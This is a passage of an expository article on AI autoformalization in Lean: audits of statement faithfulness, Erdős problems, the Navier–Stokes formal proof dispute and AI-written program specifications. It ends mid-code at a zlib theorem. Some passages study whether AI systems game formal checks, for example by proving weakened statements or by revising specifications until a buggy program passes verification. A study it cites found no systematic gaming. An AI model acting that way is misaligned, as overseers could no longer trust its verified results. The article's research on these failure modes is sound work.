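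Lee and colleagues saw the same pattern on a larger set, 1,966 exercises from Dummit and Foote's textbook *Abstract Algebra*. GPT-5 with a single attempt produced code that compiled, at least in part, for 44.1% of the exercises. OpenAI's coding agent Codex, which used GPT-5 in a loop with the compiler, did so for 95.5%. But when Claude Opus 4.7 graded the output files for meaning, it rated 45.1% of the single-attempt files and 51.2% of the Codex files as faithful. Nobody calibrated those grades against experts, so the comparison is more informative than the absolute numbers.

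That project aimed to build a reliable collection of exercises, and so far 430 have passed its review. Converting scanned pages to text and drafting the Lean code took little human work once the tools were in place. Checking the statements took the most time. A contributor rewrites each exercise as a self-contained claim and makes sure the Lean code matches it, then a second mathematician compares the two again. The contributors were mathematicians with doctorates and advanced graduate students, and they still made mistakes. One exercise asks for a proof that the inverse of a product a₁a₂…aₙ is the product of the inverses in reverse order. Claude Opus 4.7 noticed that the first Lean version, written by a person, kept the inverses in the original order.

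Two audits examined Aristotle, a prover from Harmonic that can write both the formal statement and its proof. *From 67% to 97%* (igorrivin, 2026) tested it on 823 problems from a classic collection by Pólya and Szegő. Aristotle returned complete, machine-checked proofs for 97.6% of them, but only 67.3% of its statements expressed the problem correctly. So for at least 30% of the problems, Lean accepted a proof that did not settle the original problem. One problem says that weights of 1, 3, 9, 27 and so on, placed in either pan of a balance, can weigh any whole number in exactly one way. Aristotle proved that a way exists but left out that it is the only one.

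This is a small audit by one person, who uses it to promote a competing system that scores 97.4%. In two of its three examples, Aristotle proved preliminary results but never stated the main theorem, which a reader would probably notice sooner than a missing "exactly one". Zhang and colleagues had three reviewers independently grade Aristotle's versions of 59 of their textbook statements. The majority judged 47 of them (80%) faithful.

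### Experts also write unfaithful statements

Human experts often make such errors too, so these rates look less bad by comparison. *ProofNet* introduced a benchmark of 371 problems, mostly from undergraduate textbooks, each stated in English and in Lean, with the Lean written by hand by experts. *Ground False*, presented at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026, audited 367 of them using Lean proofs, a language model that judged faithfulness, and human review. It found that 104 of the Lean statements were mathematically false (28%) and another 100 were not false but did not match the English (27%). Together, these make up 56% of the audited statements.

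The measured share of unfaithful statements depends on how strict the auditors are. *Ground False* calls such judgments subjective, and when Zhang and colleagues compared their reviewers on the hardest cases, pairs of reviewers agreed only about 70% to 75% of the time. Across six other benchmarks, the same audit procedure found that the share of unfaithful statements ranged from 4.8% to 60.0%. *Ground False* attributes most of that spread to how carefully people built each benchmark.

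Researchers use these benchmarks to measure AI provers, so the errors distort the results. No prover can prove a false statement, so false statements lower the highest possible score. When a statement is too weak, a prover gets credit for solving an easier problem. *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking* uses corrected problems to show that defects can raise or lower reported scores.

*miniF2F-Lean Revisited* tested AI systems on school mathematics competition problems from start to finish. A system reads each problem in English, writes the Lean statement and proves it, and gets credit only if the statement it proved matches the English. The best reported accuracies were 97% for translation and 69% for proof. If success at the two steps were independent, about 67% of the problems should have been solved correctly, but the best combination solved about 36%. Much of the shortfall came from the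 benchmark, whose English and Lean versions disagreed on more than half of the problems.

### Where the errors come from

Formal Conjectures, Google DeepMind's collection of problems in Lean, keeps a record of misformalizations, formal statements that are not faithful. The collection has grown to 7,559 statements, of which 1,642 are open problems. *Formal Conjectures* (2026) sorts the 291 misformalizations that contributors have corrected into three levels, according to how much of the fault lies with the source text:

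| Level | Type of error | Typical case | Corrected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Translation | Syntactic | A misplaced bracket changes what an expression means | 9 (3%) |
| Translation | Semantic | The author overlooks how Lean defines something, such as 0 being a natural number | 103 (35%) |
| Translation | Misrepresentation | The Lean code omits an assumption or uses the wrong quantifier | 140 (48%) |
| Underspecified | Implicit convention | The source omits a condition that experts take for granted | 23 (8%) |
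| Source | Reporting | The question changed as people copied it | 15 (5%) |
| Source | Mathematical | The original question is not the one its author intended | 1 (0.3%) |

A semantic error can be tiny. This definition is supposed to say that all coefficients of a polynomial are odd:

```
-- first version
def Polynomial.HasOddCoeffs (f : Polynomial ℤ) : Prop :=
  ∀ i : ℕ, Odd (f.coeff i)

-- corrected version
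def Polynomial.HasOddCoeffs (f : Polynomial ℤ) : Prop :=
  ∀ i ≤ f.natDegree, Odd (f.coeff i)
```

The first version requires the coefficient of xⁱ to be odd for every natural number i. The polynomial x² + x + 1 should qualify, since its coefficients are 1, 1 and 1. But Lean also gives it a coefficient of 0 for x³, x⁴ and every higher power, and 0 is even. No polynomial satisfies the first version, so every theorem that begins "for all polynomials with odd coefficients" holds vacuously. The corrected version requires odd coefficients only up to the polynomial's degree.

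About 87% of the corrected errors are translation errors, which a Lean expert can usually fix by reading the source carefully. The other 39 are harder to fix because someone has to know the field well enough to correct the source itself.

The counts don't measure how often AI makes errors, because people wrote the early statements by hand and AI tools have helped with most of the recent ones. The counts also include only errors that somebody found. The maintainers find many of these with test lemmas and by using provers to try to disprove statements, so the counts probably over-represent errors that make a statement false.

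### When the question itself is faulty

On 30 November 2025, members of Lean's online forum discussed the news that Aristotle had proved Erdős Problem 124, a question about whole numbers that had been open for almost 30 years. The thread, *Erdos 124 AI Solution* (Nguyễn, 2025), soon turned to what exactly Aristotle had proved. Kevin Buzzard wanted someone who knew the problem to confirm the formal statement before anyone got excited.

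One difficulty was that the Lean statement, which came from Formal Conjectures, contained an unintended assumption. This was harmless because Aristotle's proof never used it. The other was that Erdős had asked two versions of the problem. The harder one appeared in a 1996 paper with three co-authors, and the easier one in two problem collections that he published alone in 1997. Aristotle solved the easier one, with a proof short enough for a mathematics competition. Thomas Bloom, who runs a website that collects Erdős's problems, confirmed that the proof was correct for a problem that Erdős had asked.

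Bloom suggested that Erdős might have had the harder version in mind in 1997 and miswritten it. He called this speculation and gave a reason to doubt it. The 1996 paper does not mention the easy solution, so its authors may have overlooked it. If Bloom's guess is right, the formal statement matched the printed question but not the one Erdős intended, and comparing the Lean code with the printed question could not have revealed the difference.

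Problem 978 concerns a polynomial f of degree k that has whole-number coefficients and does not factor into smaller polynomials. The original question was whether f(n) is (k − 2)-power-free for infinitely many n, where a number is m-power-free if it is not divisible by the mth power of any prime. Contributors to Formal Conjectures tried several times to state this in Lean and found that the original question needed more assumptions.

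A small example shows why. Take

> f(n) = n(n + 1)(n + 2)(n + 3)(n + 4) + 8.

This polynomial has degree 5 and does not factor. Any five consecutive whole numbers include at least two even ones, one of which is a multiple of 4, so their product is a multiple of 8. Every value f(n) is therefore divisible by 2³, and none is 3-power-free. The answer to the original question is no for this f, but only because 8 divides every value, which is not what makes the problem interesting. Degree 3 fails because a 1-power-free number has no prime divisors, so f(n) would have to be 1 or −1, which happens only finitely often.

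The revised question on Bloom's site requires that k is greater than 3 and not a power of two, and that for every prime p, some value f(n) is not divisible by p^(k − 2). A mathematician reading the old version would probably have assumed some of these conditions without thinking.

Textbooks contain such gaps too. One of Lee and colleagues' exercises asks the student to show that, for an odd prime p and a positive integer n, (1 + p) raised to the power pⁿ⁻² does not leave remainder 1 on division by pⁿ. For n = 1 the exponent is p⁻¹, which is not a whole number, so a human reader assumes that n is at least 2. In Lean, subtracting natural numbers gives 0 when the result would be negative, so pⁿ⁻² becomes p⁰ = 1. Aristotle found that the claim then fails for n = 1 and p = 3, because 4 leaves remainder 1 on division by 3.

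### Whether a proof vindicates the statement

A natural reply to these error rates is that most bad statements will never get a proof, so if an AI system proves a statement, that is good evidence that the statement was right. *Formal Conjectures* makes a version of this argument when it says that the risk of misformalization remains until someone provides a full proof.

A proof does rule out a false statement. It would have exposed the matrix example above, because nobody can prove that the set containing only the zero matrix contains the identity. But, as with the empty-list program, it does not expose a statement that says too little. The ProofNet audit makes it possible to estimate how much each kind matters. Suppose a perfect prover proved every statement that the audit did not find false:

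> 367 − 104 = 263 proved statements, of which 100 are unfaithful
>
> 100 / 263 ≈ 38%

Before the proofs, 204 of the 367 statements (56%) were unfaithful. If every provable statement were proved, 263 statements would remain, all with valid proofs, and 38% of them would still be unfaithful.

An unfaithful formal statement does less harm when it says more than the source, because a proof of a stronger claim also establishes the weaker one. An audit of a fixed set of 100 non-open statements from Formal Conjectures, about half of them solved research problems, found that at least 14 were unfaithful. Seven of these had shifted slightly in meaning but remained valid problems that were at least as hard, four were unprovable as written, and three claimed less than they should have. Proving every provable statement would have filtered out the four unprovable ones and left the other ten among the remaining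 96.

In another respect, 38% could be too low. Real provers prove only some statements, and weak statements are easier to prove, so the first proofs for a hard set of problems may disproportionately be proofs of faulty statements. Adamczewski (2026), in *OEIS Open*, also expects misformalized conjectures to be easier to resolve. This can happen without models intending to distort the problem, and *Do LLMs Game Formalization?* found no evidence that they systematically do so when they write the statement and the proof together. The maintainers of Formal Conjectures still inspect the statement by hand whenever someone resolves an open problem.

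AI-written formal statements have a better record when the statements are simple. Adamczewski's benchmark contains 492 open conjectures about integer sequences, which a Gemini-based agent had translated into Lean for an earlier project. People reviewed the 44 that project had resolved and found none misformalized. With a sample of that size, the true error rate among resolved conjectures could still be as high as about 7%. Adamczewski points out that these conjectures mostly need only whole numbers and elementary operations, so they avoid the long chains of definitions where errors can go unnoticed.

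### What newer models get right

Earlier models got most statements wrong. *Reliable Evaluation and Benchmarks for Statement Autoformalization* (2024) contains 3,752 hand-labelled translations by language models, of which 1,142 (30%) matched the original.

In October 2026, Zhang and colleagues gave their 227 textbook statements to two much newer models, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5. Each model had one attempt per statement and no access to the compiler. GPT-6 Astra's code compiled for 94.3% of the statements and Claude Opus 5.5's for 96.0%, compared with 23.8% for GPT-5.2 under the same conditions. GPT-5.2, this time the only judge, accepted 83.3% of the statements from each newer model, compared with 20.7% of its own.

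The judge, GPT-5.2, was responsible for many of the remaining failures. Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol reviewed the 54 statements that had compiled but that the judge had rejected, using Lean to settle some of the disputed points, and found translation errors in only four. In one case the two newer models had written identical text, and the judge gave one copy 10 out of 10 and the other 2.

Simple arithmetic explains why a judge that was useful for an older system stops being useful for a better one. Let e be the share of a system's compiling statements that are unfaithful, m the share of unfaithful statements that the judge wrongly accepts, and f the share of faithful statements that it wrongly rejects. Then

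> share of rejections that are real errors = e(1 − m) / (e(1 − m) + (1 − e)f).

If a judge accepts 10% of wrong statements and rejects 10% of correct ones (m = f = 10%), 79% of its rejections are real errors when the system is wrong 30% of the time, but only 8% are when the system is wrong 1% of the time. Most of the rejections will therefore be the judge's mistakes if someone measures a current model with last year's judge.

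The newer models have clearly reduced the crudest errors. GPT-5.2 without tools often produced code that did not compile, and older specialized translators often wrote tautologies, conclusions of `True`, or assumptions that nothing can satisfy. One of the four remaining errors is more subtle. Claude Opus 5.5 wrote a statement that was supposed to count the essentially different group structures on a set of n elements, but Lean used the set's built-in multiplication instead of the multiplication from each structure being counted, which made the statement false for n = 4.

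The newer models' overall error rate is still unknown. The four errors amount to 0.5% of GPT-6 Astra's compiling statements and 1.4% of Claude Opus 5.5's, but nobody checked the statements the judge had accepted. The reviewing procedure misses about one error in six, Claude Opus 5.5 was partly reviewing its own work, and both models may have seen these textbooks in training. None of the statements came from research mathematics, where Mathlib more often lacks the necessary definitions.

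Better translation also makes faults in the source matter more. Nine of the 227 textbook statements (4%) are false as printed, more than the number of translation errors found in either model's output. For example, a claim about products of compact spaces fails if one of the spaces is empty. Claude Opus 5.5 added the missing assumption, while GPT-6 Astra translated the false claim literally. Either choice can be right, depending on whether the user wants the statement as printed or as its author meant it.

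## The Navier–Stokes dispute over what a formal proof confirms

On 8 September 2026 OpenAI announced that its AI agents had solved the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the Clay Mathematics Institute's seven Millennium Prize Problems. It released a written proof and a Lean proof. Mathematicians disagreed about whether the official wording of the problem, which the Lean statement follows, captures the question they care about. Critics also pointed out that the Lean proof differs from the written one, so checking the first in Lean does not verify the second.

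### What OpenAI proved

The Navier–Stokes equations apply Newton's second law to a fluid with viscosity, or internal friction. In the official problem description, Fefferman (2022), in *Existence and Smoothness of the Navier–Stokes Equation*, sets them out for a velocity u and a pressure p. In compact notation they are

> ∂u/∂t + (u · ∇)u = νΔu − ∇p + f,  div u = 0.

The left side of the first equation is the acceleration of a small piece of fluid. On the right are friction, pressure and an external force f, such as gravity. The second equation means that nothing can compress the fluid. The problem is whether a fluid that starts out moving smoothly always continues to do so, or whether its speed can grow without limit in a finite time, which mathematicians call blowup. A solver can win the prize by proving any one of four statements:

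| Statement | Space | External force | Claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Infinite | None | Every smooth starting motion has a smooth solution for all time |
| B | Periodic | None | The same |
| C | Infinite | A smooth force of the solver's choice | For some starting motion and force, no smooth solution lasts for all time |
| D | Periodic | A smooth force of the solver's choice | The same |

OpenAI's agents proved C and D. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) describes a vortex that starts from rest and spirals inward, becoming narrower and faster while its total energy stays finite. A group of about 10,000 agents found the proof in 88 hours. GPT-6 Astra needed another 17 hours to write and check the Lean version.

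Any velocity field solves the first equation for some force, since one can insert the field and define f as whatever is left over. *Regularity of asymptotically axisymmetric solutions to the 3D Navier-Stokes equations* (Constantin, Ignatova and Vicol, 2026) explains that OpenAI's construction defines its force this way. The hard part is making the enormous terms cancel precisely enough that the force stays smooth even at the moment of blowup. Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math's $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* traces the approach to Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa, who had already produced blowup in related equations with rougher forces.

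### What the earlier Lean statement secures

The statement that the agents proved in Lean comes from Google DeepMind's collection of open problems, not from the agents. *Formal Conjectures* reports that OpenAI changed only its imports, attributes, namespace and notation. If the agents had written it, readers would have had to check it for slips that made the problem easier. Allowing an infinite force, for example, would make it much easier to prove. People had written and reviewed this statement before any proof existed, as with Mathlib's statement of the Riemann hypothesis. The same collection supplied the formal statements for two other results of 2026, a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture and a solution of the Hopf problem about the six-dimensional sphere.

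An early statement can still be wrong. For example, contributors have corrected misformalizations in the same collection. *Millennium Prize Problems in Lean 4*, a separate collection, includes compiled tests that show why certain formulations of its problems are not valid targets.

The official text also needed a correction. Fefferman's errata add that, in the periodic setting, the pressure must be periodic too. Without that condition, the pressure could fall steadily in one direction, and a fluid at rest could start moving with no external force. A literal formalization of the original wording would have omitted this condition too.

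### Whether the official wording asked the right question

The official wording of C and D allows a force, but most experts write the problem without one. According to Scientific American's *AI may have just solved a million-dollar math problem*, these experts had assumed that the force made no difference to whether blowup occurs, and some may now feel that OpenAI used a loophole. Disproving A would require showing that blowup can happen with no force, which OpenAI's proof does not do. As far as this proof goes, A and C could both be true.

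Fefferman wrote that he chose the four statements to give solvers "reasonable leeway" while keeping the heart of the problem, and he told Quanta Magazine that he was thrilled by the solution. If faithfulness depends on what the author intended, these remarks suggest that the formal statement is faithful. Under its *Millennium Prize Rules*, the Clay Mathematics Institute judges a solution against the official description, but it also requires general acceptance among mathematicians and a two-year wait after publication. OpenAI does not intend to claim the prize.

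Constantin and colleagues later proved that a vortex with the symmetric core and growth pattern of OpenAI's cannot blow up if the force either vanishes near the singular point or is real analytic, which means that a power series gives its values near every point. Analyticity is a stricter condition than smoothness, so OpenAI's construction would not have solved the problem if the official text had required an analytic force.

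In *Density of Forces Producing Navier–Stokes Blowup*, Cao, Chi and Nie (2026) used OpenAI's solution to find forces that produce blowup arbitrarily close to any smooth force, including no force at all. This holds when closeness is measured by the overall size of the difference, but fails for measures that are more sensitive to fine-scale variation. The force can therefore be very weak in one reasonable sense, but this construction still needs one. Mathematicians have to decide whether that answers the question people cared about, and a second formal proof of C would not help them.

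### Proving a theorem and translating a proof

In October 2026 the mathematicians Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen criticized a different inference from OpenAI's Lean code. *Navier-Stokes Lost in Translation* distinguishes two tasks that people call autoformalization. In the first, the theorem already has a faithful Lean statement, and an AI system uses a written proof as a guide to finding a formal one. Any proof that Lean accepts counts as success. In the second, the system translates a whole text, and every definition, lemma and argument must keep its meaning.

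OpenAI's code confirms the theorem, but readers can easily assume that it also confirms the paper's reasoning. The Next Web's *OpenAI publishes its Navier-Stokes proof* described a Lean proof as something that "removes the need to take the company's word for the mathematics", which is true only of the theorem.

Bastounis and colleagues summarize the first task as a loop:

1. The AI system receives a faithful Lean statement and a written proof.
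2. It drafts a Lean proof, using the written proof as a guide.
3. Lean checks whether the draft proves the statement.
4. If the draft fails, the system revises it and Lean checks again.
5. The system returns the first draft that passes.

No step compares the draft with the written proof. If the written proof contains an error, the system has to depart from it to finish.

They tried this on GPT-6 Astra with the theorem that p(x) = x³ − x² − x + 1 is never negative when x ≥ −1, which is true because p(x) = (x − 1)²(x + 1). The written proof they supplied used the wrong factorization, (x − 1)(x + 1)², and claimed that both factors are nonnegative. At x = 0 the polynomial equals 1, but the wrong factorization gives −1. They asked the model to write this argument in Lean, and it returned a valid proof with the correct factorization, so Lean's acceptance did not confirm the written proof.

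A correct proof can also change when a model translates it into Lean. One example is the proof that, for a symmetric matrix A, the sum of the diagonal entries of A² is never negative. The written proof first changes coordinates to make A diagonal, but the model's Lean proof skipped that step and used the fact that the sum is already a sum of squares.

### Where OpenAI's paper and code differ

Lemma 8.6 of OpenAI's paper concerns the equation Nφ = F, where F is a smooth periodic function of two variables with average zero and N is the derivative in the direction (√2 − 1, 1). The lemma bounds the derivatives of the solution φ up to order m by the derivatives of F up to order m + 4. Bastounis and colleagues found that the closest theorem in the Lean code needs derivatives of F up to order m + 5.

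A short calculation explains the difference. Write F as a sum of waves, each with a frequency k that consists of two whole numbers. Up to constant factors, three things determine the size of each wave's contribution to the derivatives of φ:

- Solving the equation multiplies it by at most 1 + |k|.
- Taking m derivatives multiplies it by at most (1 + |k|)^m.
- If F has m + 4 bounded derivatives, its waves shrink at least as fast as (1 + |k|)^(−m − 4).

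Multiplying these gives

> (1 + |k|) · (1 + |k|)^m · (1 + |k|)^(−m − 4) = (1 + |k|)^(−3).

In two dimensions, the sum over all frequencies converges if the exponent is below −2, so −3 is enough and the paper's lemma is correct. The Lean code uses a sum with exponent −4, which requires one more derivative. This makes the Lean lemma weaker, but it is still enough for the theorem because a smooth function has derivatives of every order.

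The other mismatch is in the uniqueness part of the proof. Statement C claims that no smooth solution lasts for all time, so exhibiting one solution that blows up isn't enough. The proof must also show that this solution is the only one. At one step, the paper bounds a pressure term using a theorem cited from the literature. The Lean code splits the term differently and relies on a simpler fact, which leads to a different bound that is hard to compare with the paper's. A Lean proof can't rely on a citation, so an AI system writing one has good reason to choose steps that are easy to prove.

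Bastounis and colleagues concede that the Lean code shows that the theorem is correct, and they do not claim that the written proof is wrong. Their examples show only that Lean did not check these parts of it. They describe the manual checking as very time-consuming, but GPT-6 Astra found each mismatch in a little over three minutes when they asked it to compare the relevant passage with the code. It may therefore be practical to add a comparison step to the loop, even if people still have to confirm the AI's findings.

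### Who needs the written proof

OpenAI described its code as formalizations of "the results presented in" its papers, which could mean the main theorems or every lemma. If it means only the main theorems, the criticism is misplaced. Buzzard's four questions about a Lean proof don't mention a paper, and in November 2026 the Lean and Mathlib communities certified the proof of the Riemann hypothesis even though it had no accompanying paper. Someone who only wants to know whether a theorem is true doesn't need the written proof.

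The criticism matters more to someone who wants to know why the theorem is true. Bastounis and colleagues worry that mathematicians will accept a faulty written proof because a different proof passed in Lean, and then learn the wrong lessons from the faulty one. They also worry that future AI models will train on the error. The day before OpenAI's announcement, Tristan Buckmaster of New York University and Levent Alpöge released a proof of blowup for the Euler equations, which describe fluids without viscosity. They had verified it in Lean more than two weeks earlier, but Quanta Magazine reports that Buckmaster called one of the accompanying papers "AI slop" and apologized for it.

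Mathematicians have started to work through OpenAI's argument. Lei and Ren's *Finite-Time Blowup for Navier-Stokes with Smooth Forcing, Part I* (2026) rebuilds the collapsing vortex in readable form. Their *Finite-Time Blowup for Navier-Stokes with Smooth Forcing, Part II* (2026) explains how small oscillations cancel the vortex's remaining error. The two papers run to more than 280 pages and claim no original mathematics. They are good evidence that OpenAI's strategy works, but they don't certify every line of its paper, because Lei and Ren carry out some steps differently. Constantin and colleagues, who studied the same construction, state that they have not verified it.

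Translating whole books can produce errors in the theorems as well as the proofs. Bastounis and colleagues recount that in spring 2026 Meta announced Lean versions of 26 mathematics textbooks, with 45,000 verified declarations. Meta reported that its system had formalized 56% of the target statements in one book, but a Lean user who examined them found none that were accurate. Another user found that in the algebraic geometry text, the system had proved exactly the results already in Mathlib. Meta had relied mostly on other AI systems to check faithfulness.

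### Harder than the halting problem

Bastounis and colleagues also argue that no AI system could translate all mathematical text faithfully. They imagine a textbook that lists polynomials and picks one of them, p. Its author defines N as the smallest natural number n for which p(n, x₁, …, xₖ) = 0 has no solution in natural numbers x₁, …, xₖ. The author then sets r = 1/(N + 1) and remarks that (r + 1)² = r² + 2r + 1. The algebra is trivial, but if the equation has a solution for every n, neither N nor r exists.

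Lean might not reveal the problem. If p = x₁ + x₂ − n, then x₁ = n and x₂ = 0 is a solution for every n, so N does not exist. But Lean's function for the smallest element of a set of natural numbers returns 0 when the set is empty. A translation that uses this function gives N = 0 and r = 1, and Lean accepts the identity.

They define a trustworthy translator as one that always either translates a text faithfully or reports that it cannot be translated. Such a translator would therefore have to decide, for any polynomial in the list, whether N exists. They compare this with the halting problem, the problem of deciding whether any given computer program will eventually stop. Alan Turing proved that no program can solve it.

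Suppose a magical device could solve the halting problem. For a particular n, one could write a program that tries all values of x₁, …, xₖ and stops if it finds a solution, then use the device to determine whether the program stops. But this settles only one value of n, and if N does not exist, checking values one at a time would never end. Bastounis and colleagues prove that even with the device, no method works for every polynomial when k is at least 9. More elaborate definitions of N make the problem harder still, with no upper limit.

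This rules out a procedure that gives the right answer for every possible text, but a particular text can still be judged correctly, and the example x₁ + x₂ − n took one line to settle. Similarly, programmers regularly prove that particular programs stop, although no method works for all programs. A mathematician given an arbitrary polynomial from the list could not always tell whether N exists either, so the theorem gives no reason to trust human translators over AI systems.

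The impossibility also depends on requiring the translator to give a verdict every time. A translator that may answer "I don't know" avoids it, and Bastounis and colleagues accept that an AI system will have to give that answer in many cases. The translator could also write "if N exists, then …", or leave the existence of N as a marked gap in the Lean code. It is debatable whether either is faithful to an author who assumed N exists, but the meaning of the textbook's definition is clear. The hard part is finding out whether anything satisfies it, which is more a mathematical problem than a translation problem.

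The mismatches in the Navier–Stokes code arose because the system had to produce a proof that Lean would accept, and slightly weaker statements were enough for that. The Lean version of Lemma 8.6, for example, needs an extra derivative, although the original lemma is unambiguous and nothing uncomputable prevented a faithful translation.

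## What a program is proved to do

Unlike the Navier–Stokes problem, which had an official wording that mathematicians could argue about, most software has no official statement of its requirements. They are scattered across documentation, tests, user complaints and programmers' memories, so anyone specifying a program first has to find out what it should do.

### Why programs are harder to specify than theorems

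Programmers rely on many unwritten assumptions. *The Specification Spectrum* gives the example of a developer who installs a library after reading a short description and a few function signatures. An update can break the developer's assumptions within days.

A formal specification has to settle such questions, and even a small component raises several. Tolmach and Klaus (2026), in *The proof is in the spec*, take the example of a concurrent queue, a waiting list that several parts of a program use at the same time. Before anyone can prove anything about it, someone has to decide:

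- whether items must leave in the order in which they arrived
- whether simultaneous operations must appear to happen one at a time
- whether the queue must keep working when one part of the program stalls
- whether the computer can run out of memory while adding an item
- whether code that the queue calls can use the queue again before the first call has finished.

Each set of answers gives a different theorem, and a prover can't tell which one the author wanted.

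Specifications can also be long. The seL4 team reported in 2009 that the top-level specification for its verified operating-system kernel was about 4,900 lines, more than half the length of the code. Tolmach and Klaus write that the specification took experts years. *The Specification Spectrum* argues that a complete specification for a typical business application is often longer and harder to write than the application itself, though it gives no measurements.

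Requirements also change, and a change to the code can break its proof. The seL4 team used the term "proof engineering" for structuring proofs so that they are easier to repair. ImperialViolet (2026), a blog whose author built a decompressor in Lean with help from language models, suggests that AI may make broken proofs much less of a concern, because a model can redo them. That helps when only the code changes, but when the requirement changes, someone has to revise the specification and judge it again.

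### Four errors in a program's specification

Agarwal, Neamtu and colleagues (2026), in *Verus-SpecGym*, had AI agents write specifications for 581 problems from Codeforces, a site for programming contests. Each agent read a problem in English and wrote a precondition and a postcondition for Verus, a tool that verifies programs in the language Rust. The conditions can each be too loose or too strict:

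| Error | Example | Consequence |
|---|---|---|
| Precondition allows inputs that the problem excludes | The problem promises that at least n − 1 of n rectangles share a point, but the specification omits this | Nobody can verify a correct program |
| Precondition excludes inputs that the problem allows | A search in a sorted list requires every number to be larger than the one before, which excludes repeats | A program that mishandles repeats can pass |
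| Postcondition accepts wrong outputs | The greatest common divisor of two numbers must be 1, but the specification only requires that they are not both even | A wrong program can pass |
| Postcondition rejects right outputs | A search must return a position, although −1 is the right answer when the number is missing | Nobody can verify a correct program |

The two search examples are illustrations by Agarwal and colleagues. AI agents made the other two errors.

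In the problem about common divisors, a program receives a range of whole numbers, such as 3 to 6, and has to split it into pairs whose greatest common divisor is 1. GPT-5.3 Codex wrote this condition for a pair:

```
(p.a % 2 != 0 || p.b % 2 != 0)    // a is odd or b is odd
```

The mistake is easy to overlook because every correct pair satisfies the condition. But 3 and 6 also satisfy it, even though both are divisible by 3, so a program that answered (4, 5) and (3, 6) would meet the specification.

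Another problem asks for four sticks that form a rectangle with the smallest value of P²/S, where P is its perimeter and S its area. GPT-5.3 Codex defined a function that compares two rectangles by this value but never used it in the postcondition, so the specification accepts any rectangle the sticks can form. A reader who saw the function's definition might easily assume that the specification required the smallest value.

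The missing promise about rectangles has the opposite effect: no program can meet the specification for every input. The program has to find a point that lies in at least n − 1 of the rectangles, and such a point may not exist if the rectangles can be anywhere. Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.3 Codex both left out the promise. On a different problem, Gemini 3.1 Pro described the right answers with a complicated union of intervals that excluded some of them, while Claude Opus 4.6 succeeded with a simpler description.

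Of the three kinds of error, only those that make a correct program impossible to verify tend to come to light, because somebody will look into why a proof keeps failing.

### How often AI-written program specifications are right

Agarwal and colleagues graded the specifications by running them on test cases. A Verus specification is a logical statement that a computer can't normally run, so they extended a feature of Verus that turns specifications into executable checks. Each specification had to accept valid inputs and correct outputs, and reject invalid inputs and incorrect outputs. Many of the tests came from "hacks", inputs that contestants had devised to break one another's programs.

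Gemini 3.1 Pro passed every test on 77.8% of the problems, GPT-5.3 Codex on 57.8% and Claude Opus 4.6 on 51.1%. Three open-weight models scored between 21.5% and 25.5%. GPT-5.3 Codex would have scored 76.6% if the tests had checked only whether a specification accepts what it should, so for roughly a fifth of the problems its specification also accepted something it should not.

The results varied a great deal between attempts. When GPT-5.3 Codex tried all the problems three times, it succeeded at least once on 75.6% of them but all three times on only 34.8%. It was also better at writing programs than specifications. Agarwal and colleagues could test its ordinary code on 187 of the problems it had failed to specify, and that code solved 153 of them (82%).

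These scores are probably too low for current models, since newer ones such as GPT-6 Astra translated textbook mathematics far more accurately than their predecessors. But the scores also overstate the models' ability in some respects, because a finite set of tests misses some errors and contest problems come with unusually careful descriptions of what the program must do.

A different way of grading can make specifications look much worse than they are. *How Powerful Are LLMs in Generating Formal Program Specifications?* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2026) had six models write specifications in Rocq for 164 short programming tasks. An AI prover had to prove that each specification accepted hundreds of correct examples, and it also looked for wrong examples that the specification accepted. The best model, Gemini 3 Pro Preview, passed on 28.0% of the tasks.

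Experts had also written and reviewed specifications for all 164 tasks, which took them several person-weeks. The same prover could show that 30.5% of these specifications accepted all the correct examples. The low scores therefore reflect the prover's limits more than flaws in the specifications. A successful proof is good evidence, but the prover may fail only because it is too weak.

Yang and colleagues designed their test as an easier alternative to *CLEVER*, a benchmark by Thakur, Lee and colleagues. *CLEVER* requires a proof that the model's specification is equivalent to a hidden one, as well as a verified program. Yang and colleagues put the success rate on it at 0.6%. The *CLEVER* poster includes a sorting specification that mistakenly requires the input list, rather than the output, to be in order.

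### Specifications that copy the bug

Many programs are written long before anyone specifies them. Ioannidis, Swamy and colleagues report on AI agents that translate unverified code into a formal language and infer its specification in the process. If the code is wrong, the inferred specification may describe the mistake as the intended behaviour.

*Are LLM-Generated Formal Specifications Faithful to Their Requirements?* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) measured how often this happens, using 1,403 contest programs in C, of which 903 gave wrong answers. Three models wrote specifications from the English requirement and the code, without being told whether the code was right. A standard verifier then checked each program against that specification. If the program is faulty, a faithful specification should make verification fail.

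One of their examples shows why copying the code is tempting. A rhombus of order 1 is a single cell, and each higher order adds all the cells that share a side with the previous rhombus. A correct program computes the number of cells in a rhombus of order n as 2n(n − 1) + 1. When GPT-5.5 saw only the code, it wrote a postcondition with the same formula, and the verifier proved it immediately. When GPT-5.5 also saw the requirement, it defined the rhombus step by step, as the requirement does in English, and the verifier could not prove that this definition agreed with the formula. If the program had contained a wrong formula, such as 2n(n + 1) + 1, the verifier would have proved a postcondition copied from the code just as easily.

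Each of the three models wrote a correct specification for only about a quarter of the faulty programs, by Wang and colleagues' classification. In total, 185 of the 2,709 specifications for faulty programs (6.8%) let the program pass. Of these, 111 followed the faulty code and 74 were too weak to exclude the fault.

A false acceptance rate of 6.8% may seem low, but the verifier also rejected most of the correct programs, accepting only 18.5% of them. If half of all programs are faulty, then

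> share of accepted programs that are faulty = 6.8 / (6.8 + 18.5) ≈ 27%.

The same calculation gives about 13% for GPT-5.5, the strongest of the three models. Wang and colleagues had switched off extended reasoning, so the models may be capable of better results.

The models could also revise their specifications using the verifier's feedback. This helped overall, but GPT-5.5's specifications for faulty programs were best after the first revision and then got worse. A failed proof can mean that either the specification or the program is wrong, and the verifier's feedback doesn't show which. A model that keeps revising its specification until the proof succeeds can therefore end up with one that describes the bug as correct behavior.

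### What the zlib proof left out

In early 2026 Kim Morrison of the Lean FRO had Claude convert zlib, a very widely used compression library, from C to Lean and prove properties of the result. CC (2026), in *My Lean 4 Experience and the Future of Software*, counts about 660 Claude sessions over two months. De Moura presents this as the main theorem, shown here with a translation:

```
theorem zlib_decompressSingle_compress
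    (data : ByteArray)                          -- for every sequence of bytes
    (level : UInt8)                             -- and every compression level,
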